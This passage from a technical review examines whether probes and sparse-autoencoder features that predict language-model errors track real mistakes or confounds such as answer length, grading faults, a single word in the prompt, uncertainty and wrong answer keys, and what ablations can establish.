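The signal may not be specific to the model's internal state. A simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The probe may mainly detect responses that are heading for an early conclusion, which on these puzzles were more often wrong. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Kirin looked at timing only after the main result, so this explanation needs a test on new data.

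Other tests were inconclusive. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On a closely related model given the same logic puzzles, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. The evidence for a signal within questions therefore comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

### How grading faults affect the comparison

Kirin's first test on GSM8K labeled many correct answers as wrong. The model could write at most 224 tokens, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. In a check on 600 problems, the original procedure had marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong when they were right. These made up about four fifths of the errors it recorded.

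Any feature that was active on long solutions would have correlated with these recorded errors. Comparing answers to the same problem would not have fixed this, because a short solution that finished could be paired with an equally good one that ran out of tokens. The original test also gave the probe each solution only up to the point where the reference number first appeared, so the length of that text depended on the correct answer.

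Less obvious grading choices can also affect the results. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the initial grader used the last answer it gave. Using the first answer instead changed only 77 of 1,745 labels on the original logic questions, but the AUROC of the fine-tuned text reader fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. The held-out set had only 29 wrong answers after this change, so a comparison between the text reader and the probe is fragile.

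*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a similar problem with graders that look for keywords. Whether an answer contains the keywords depends partly on its length and format, which hidden states also reflect. With keyword labels, probes on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.856, and a baseline using ten visible properties had 0.870. After two language models regraded the answers, the share counted as fully correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. On one model, the baseline then reached 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes.

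### Position in a chain of thought

Token position is a further confound for a probe that reads many tokens of one response, because tokens near the start may differ systematically from those near the end. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the hidden state at each token of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. The labels therefore don't show whether the original answer was right.

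Probes distinguished the two kinds of state with an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B, across 25 tasks. Earlier states recover the answer more often, so the probes might only have been detecting position. To check, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. This kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between a state and its label. The new probes averaged 0.55 and 0.53, which is 0.284 and 0.263 below the original probes before rounding, so position explains little of the result.

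This control does not hold the question constant. The model wrote one chain per question, so two states at the same position come from different questions, and a probe could still score well by recognising questions whose chains recover often. Researchers would need several chains per question to match states on both question and position.

Their other experiment suggests that much of the difference between recovering and failed states is specific to each question. Turning Llama's hidden state towards a direction computed from the question's own states raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Averaging these directions over a task removed the gain. They needed the correct answers to compute the directions, and the recovering states may simply contain information about those answers.

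### Limits of the same-question comparison

Only questions with both right and wrong answers contribute. If a model is right half the time, four attempts will include both outcomes 88% of the time, but at 99% accuracy this falls to 4%. Of Kirin's 1,164 harder questions, only 130 produced a usable pair. The comparison also excludes questions that a model always gets wrong, and a strong proxy could be why it always gets them wrong.

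A more basic limitation is that comparing answers to the same question removes any proxy in the question along with the question's difficulty. Suppose a model tends to answer "False" whenever a statement contains the word "not". Among true statements, it is wrong on 80% of attempts when "not" is present and 10% when "not" is absent. With equal numbers of attempts on both kinds of statement, a feature that responds to "not" in the question has a pooled AUROC of 0.85 for errors. Within each question, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because its activity is the same on every attempt.

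A negative result within questions is therefore no evidence against reliance on such a proxy. To test for that reliance, researchers can remove "not" from the statement while keeping its meaning, then check whether the answers change. The same-question comparison is better suited to features that vary between attempts, such as one that responds to a skipped step. Even then, the feature may be responding to a mistake the model has already made, rather than causing it. Kirin tried seven ways of steering the model's hidden states and found no consistent change in its success rate, but the steering directions came from earlier work, not from the probe that read the first 48 tokens.

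Wrong reference answers can still reverse a pair. If a probe truly ranks 80% of pairs correctly and a random 10% of pairs are reversed, it will appear to rank 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% correctly. The harm is greatest when there are few possible answers. With open-ended questions, a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the reference, so all its attempts usually count as wrong and the question drops out of the comparison.

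## Stratifying and ablating sparse-autoencoder features that fire on wrong answers

Researchers cannot detect a misleading word in a question by comparing answers to that same question. They can instead compare different groups of questions or switch off a feature. Two 2026 preprints applied both controls to features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One studied a small 2019 model on a toy task, and the other studied two larger models on exam questions. Both found features that were more active on wrong answers, but setting these features to zero had little effect on accuracy.

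### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a language model keeps its working state in a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this list, x, has 768 entries. An SAE turns x into a much longer list of feature activities, z, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give the basic form:

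z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt state, σ sets negative values to zero, and training chooses the weights W and the offsets b and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes total activity, so that only a few features are active at once.

Each feature adds its direction, one column of W_dec, to the reconstructed state in proportion to its activity. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its activity times its direction from x. Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

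### A feature for the word "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A program generated 300 of these prompts, choosing the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each of the 24,576 features in a sparse autoencoder at layer 8, the researchers averaged the feature's activity over the last three tokens and compared failures with successes.

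Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, with a d of 2.93. Its average activity was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. An automatic label described it as responding to cryptographic keys, but in these prompts it was responding to an ordinary object:

| Object in the prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Any of the other seven | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

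The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same counts as for prompts with "the keys". It therefore adds almost no information about failure beyond the presence of that phrase. A variable equal to 1 when the prompt mentions keys and 0 otherwise would have a d of 2.91 and an AUROC of 0.84, and the feature's AUROC was 0.839.

The program chose the objects at random, so comparing them amounts to a small randomized experiment. Something about the word does cause the failures, but feature 17,491 may play no part in this.

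Some of the failures may not be mistakes about who received the keys. The scoring counts any first word other than the expected name as a failure, and "the" is a natural word after "John gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". If GPT-2 often continued this way, the feature's activity reflected a flaw in the test. Reading the model's 42 failed continuations would show how often this happened.

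A feature that seems to track reasoning may also be responding to individual words. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the features with the largest d between text containing step-by-step reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features.

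### What remains without the "keys" prompts

Testing 24,576 features at the usual 5% level would produce over 1,200 false positives if none of them had any real association with failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore used Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002, the next smallest with 0.05/24,575, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.

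By this standard, 146 features were significantly associated with failure across all 300 prompts, but only 5 across the 255 without "the keys". Much of this drop could be due to lost statistical power, since only 19 failures remained. If a feature's activity varies equally among failures and successes, it needs a d of about 0.75 to pass in the full set but about 1.6 in the smaller one. The largest d in the smaller set was about 1.40, so the five features that passed must have varied less among failures than among successes. A feature with a d of 1.2 in both sets would pass easily in the first and probably fail in the second.

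Effect sizes give a fairer comparison because the cutoff does not depend on the number of prompts. The number of features with a d above 0.8 in either direction fell from 105 to 31, a drop of 70% rather than 97%. This comparison is still rough, because d has a standard error of about 0.24 with 19 failures, and some of the thousands of features will exceed 0.8 by chance.

A better check would remove 42 failures and 3 successes at random, count the significant features, and repeat this many times. If the count usually stayed far above 5, the word, rather than the smaller sample, would explain most of the drop.

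### Ablation, raw activity and new random seeds

Moghadasi and Ghaderi set feature 17,491 to zero at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change. If this feature alone had been causing the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen sharply.

They also tried to predict failure from several sets of features, and from the 768 numbers of the residual stream without any SAE:

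| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| 10 features with the largest d | 0.837 |
| 100 features with the largest d | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Residual stream, no SAE | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction. Adding the next nine features to the first did not help either, presumably because they respond to the same 45 prompts. All ten have a d between 2.66 and 2.93.

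This near-tie also explains why the top feature changed when the researchers generated new prompts. Over five random seeds, including the original, GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts, but feature 17,491 had the largest d only once. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run. Someone who ran the study once with any of the other four seeds would have found the same weakness in the model but attributed it to a different feature.

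### Separating confidence from correctness

The second study deals with a broader confound. A model tends to be unsure on hard questions and to get them wrong, so a feature that marks uncertainty will also track errors. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate uncertainty from error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

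They measured confidence by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answers. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and the researchers left out the middle half. This gives four groups:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

Patel and colleagues classify features with two tests, neither of which uses group D. A feature is associated with uncertainty if it is more active in C than in A, since both groups contain only right answers, and with incorrectness if it is more active in B than in A, since the model was confident in both. They call a feature "confounded" if it passes both tests and "pure" if it passes only one.

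To see how much the classes depend on the cutoffs, they repeated the analysis, splitting all the questions at the median entropy. The last two columns show the share of features that stayed in the same class.

| Associated with | Llama features | Gemma features | Llama, same class | Gemma, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5% | 16.4% |
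| Both | 102 | 934 | 90.2% | 63.1% |

Only about 19 of Llama's 255 incorrectness-only features kept that classification. Most of the others moved to "both", because with more questions their association with uncertainty also became significant. A non-significant C–A comparison was therefore not good evidence that a feature was unrelated to uncertainty. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter cutoffs identify the cleanest incorrectness features, but those cutoffs also leave smaller groups, which make a second association easier to miss.

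Comparing B with A effectively matches on the model's own confidence, which risks overcontrol. The matching is also coarse. Even within the most confident quarter, wrong answers probably have somewhat higher entropy than right ones, so an "incorrectness" feature may still be tracking uncertainty.

The incorrectness-only features were also poor predictors, as a classifier that used them stayed near chance at every layer of Llama. Three "both" features at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from output entropy alone. In this study, features retained little ability to predict errors once confidence was roughly constant.

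### What suppressing the features did

Patel and colleagues suppressed up to five features of each class per layer, one at a time, at the last token of the question. Of the 137 incorrectness-only features they tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions in 7,000. In Gemma, 42% of 195 features had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points. These averages cover all the questions in that half of the data, so they could hide an effect confined to the few questions on which a feature is strongly active.

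Some uncertainty-only features mattered far more. Suppressing one at layer 31 cost Llama 10.2 points of accuracy, and the worst in Gemma cost 8.7.

The "both" features had a different effect. The researchers kept those whose individual suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, then suppressed them together on the other half of the questions:

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
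|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 55 | 61.91% | 63.01% | 0.824 | 0.205 |
| Gemma | 39 | 67.65% | 67.85% | 0.529 | 0.278 |

Suppressing the same number of random features, screened in the same way, changed almost nothing. Llama answered about 77 more questions correctly, with smaller gains on two other tests. Gemma answered about 14 more correctly, which could easily be chance if more than about 50 of its answers changed.

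The features that Patel and colleagues describe as detrimental may partly have reflected justified uncertainty, because Llama became much more confident while still getting 37% of the questions wrong.

### Wrong answer keys among the confident errors

Some MMLU answer keys are wrong, which may also explain why some features track confident errors without affecting accuracy. Patel and colleagues did not test this explanation. When a model confidently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key, the answer is marked wrong and the question goes into group B.

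Wrong keys should make up a much larger share of the recorded errors there than among uncertain answers. Suppose each quarter has 1,755 questions and 4% of the keys are wrong. Let the model be truly right on 92% of the confident quarter and 40% of the uncertain one. Ignoring questions on which both the model and the key are wrong, the expected counts are:

| | Confident quarter | Uncertain quarter |
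|---|---|---|
| Model right, key wrong | 65 | 28 |
| Model wrong, key right | 135 | 1,011 |
| False errors as a share of recorded errors | 32% | 3% |

The percentages are hypothetical, but in general, the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its recorded errors that come from wrong labels. Confident learning searches for wrong labels among similar examples, those where a model confidently disagrees with the dataset's label.

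To test this explanation, experts could relabel all of group B and a sample of group A without seeing the model's answers. If the incorrectness-only features are active mainly on questions with wrong answer keys, their association with errors will disappear after relabeling. This would also explain their lack of effect, because the model had made no mistake on those questions. If the features remain more active on true confident errors, they become better candidates for proxies, and their lack of effect needs another explanation. The 5,700 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues have already checked could provide a first estimate.

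### Testing thousands of features at once

Patel and colleagues counted a feature as associated with incorrectness if it was more active in group B and its p-value was below 0.05. They acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple testing. About 2.5% of features with no real association would pass by chance, rather than 5%, because the difference must also be in the right direction. At that rate, about 14,000 such features would produce Llama's total of 357 (255 plus 102). Llama's SAEs contain over a million features, although many are probably inactive at the last token. Without the number of features tested, we can't tell how many of the 357 associations are real.

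The move from "incorrectness only" to "both" is some evidence against pure chance, since a false positive has no obvious reason to become associated with uncertainty as well. The evidence is not strong, because both comparisons use group A, and a feature that happened to be unusually inactive in that group would tend to pass both tests.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 small both right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and correlated the activity of 24,576 SAE features with whether the answer was right. 307 features remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple testing, which compares every p-value with 0.05/24,576. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained more than 5.7% (0.238²) of the variance in correctness. Linear probes explained over 35%.

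By the same measure, the "keys" feature explains about 58% of the variance in failure on the 300 prompts, but only because one word dominated the errors. This result is not directly comparable with that of Cho and colleagues, because they supplied the answers. In their data, a feature that responds to hedging language could track wrong answers yet be unrelated to the model's own mistakes. The layers also differ: their SAE was at layer 6, while the best probe on GPT-2 used layer 11.

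Corrections such as Holm's guard against even one false positive, which makes them strict. Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false positives. In a single-author preprint, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which work as follows:

1. For each feature, create an artificial copy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels.
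2. Fit one model that predicts the labels from all the features and their copies.
3. For each feature, compute W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|.
4. Select the features with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

A feature with no real connection to the labels is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of features that score well below their copies therefore estimates how many of those scoring well above are false discoveries, and q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

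Enkhbayar applied this to 512 highly active features from a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. With q = 10%, the method selected 129 features. At most 11 other features can have lost to their copies by the margin required for selection, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would push the ratio above 10%.

A real but weak association can also fall below the threshold, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters of the features are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The guarantee is approximate here because the copies follow a bell-shaped distribution, while the activity of a sparse feature is often exactly zero.

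Knockoffs could similarly select features that track errors, with right and wrong answers in place of positive and negative reviews. But they would have trouble with the "keys" prompts, because the method needs more inputs than features, and because when ten features carry nearly the same information, none adds much to the others. Multiple-testing methods also protect only against chance associations. Feature 17,491's association with failure was real, with a Holm-adjusted p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but it came from the word "keys".

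### What an ablation can establish

If zeroing a feature changes nothing, the feature may only mark the inputs on which the model fails, or it may be a real cause whose role something else takes over. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied the same name-completion task in the same model and found parts of the network that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those parts, "backup" parts that don't normally copy the name started copying it. The "keys" result has a similar weakness, because zeroing one feature left at least nine others with nearly the same association.

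The ablation can also be applied at too late a layer or at the wrong token. By layer 8, GPT-2 may already have made its error on "the keys", in which case the feature is only left over from processing that word. Patel and colleagues intervened only at the last token, which would miss a feature that affected the answer at an earlier one. To locate the error, researchers could replace the model's internal state at "keys" with its state at "book", one layer at a time, and check which replacements restore the right name.

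Several studies suggest that information about correctness is spread over many features. In the aircraft classifier that Sharma studied, suppressing a selected feature lowered the true class's score by less than 0.1 on average. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) report in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* that ablating individual SAE features in language models has negligible effects. Cho and colleagues instead shifted the whole internal state of Qwen2-7B along a probe's direction. The error rate was 61% with the strongest shift towards wrong answers and 52% with the strongest shift towards right ones. Shifts along random directions hardly changed it.

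Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. In an October 2026 preprint, Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead measured the margin between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. They first screened out SAE features of two Gemma 3 models that depended on the correct answer's letter, the prompt format, the order of the options or the text of the question. Changing the remaining features at the question or the options moved the margin more, and corrected more wrong answers, than changing random active features did. But few answers changed, and the direction of the effect was not stable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

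Their screening also rejected 95.5% of the features selected by an earlier method, HalluSAE. The rate is high partly because a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of the four scores. If the scores were unrelated, 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of all features would fail in any one setting, however weakly they depended on what the scores measure.

When an ablation changes the output, researchers first have to rule out general damage to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) controls for this by removing an equal number of other features that are active about as often and as strongly. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, though this does not show that each feature was necessary. Patel and colleagues suppressed random features that were active but not matched on strength, so part of the contrast with the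 "both" features may reflect how active the "both" features were.

Even a well-controlled effect shows only that the network uses the feature, not that the feature is a proxy. The change in overall accuracy can point the wrong way. Suppose a network uses both the animal's shape and the pasture, and setting its pasture feature to zero changes its errors as follows:

| Images | Errors before | Errors after |
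|---|---|---|
| 1,930 with the animal's usual background | 97 (5%) | 232 (12%) |
| 70 with the other animal's background | 21 (30%) | 8 (12%) |
| All 2,000 | 118 (5.9%) | 240 (12%) |

Errors double overall, so the pasture feature would count as essential by the criterion Patel and colleagues use. Only the second row shows that the feature was causing errors. Zeroing a feature the network is meant to use, such as one for the animal's shape, should increase errors in both rows.
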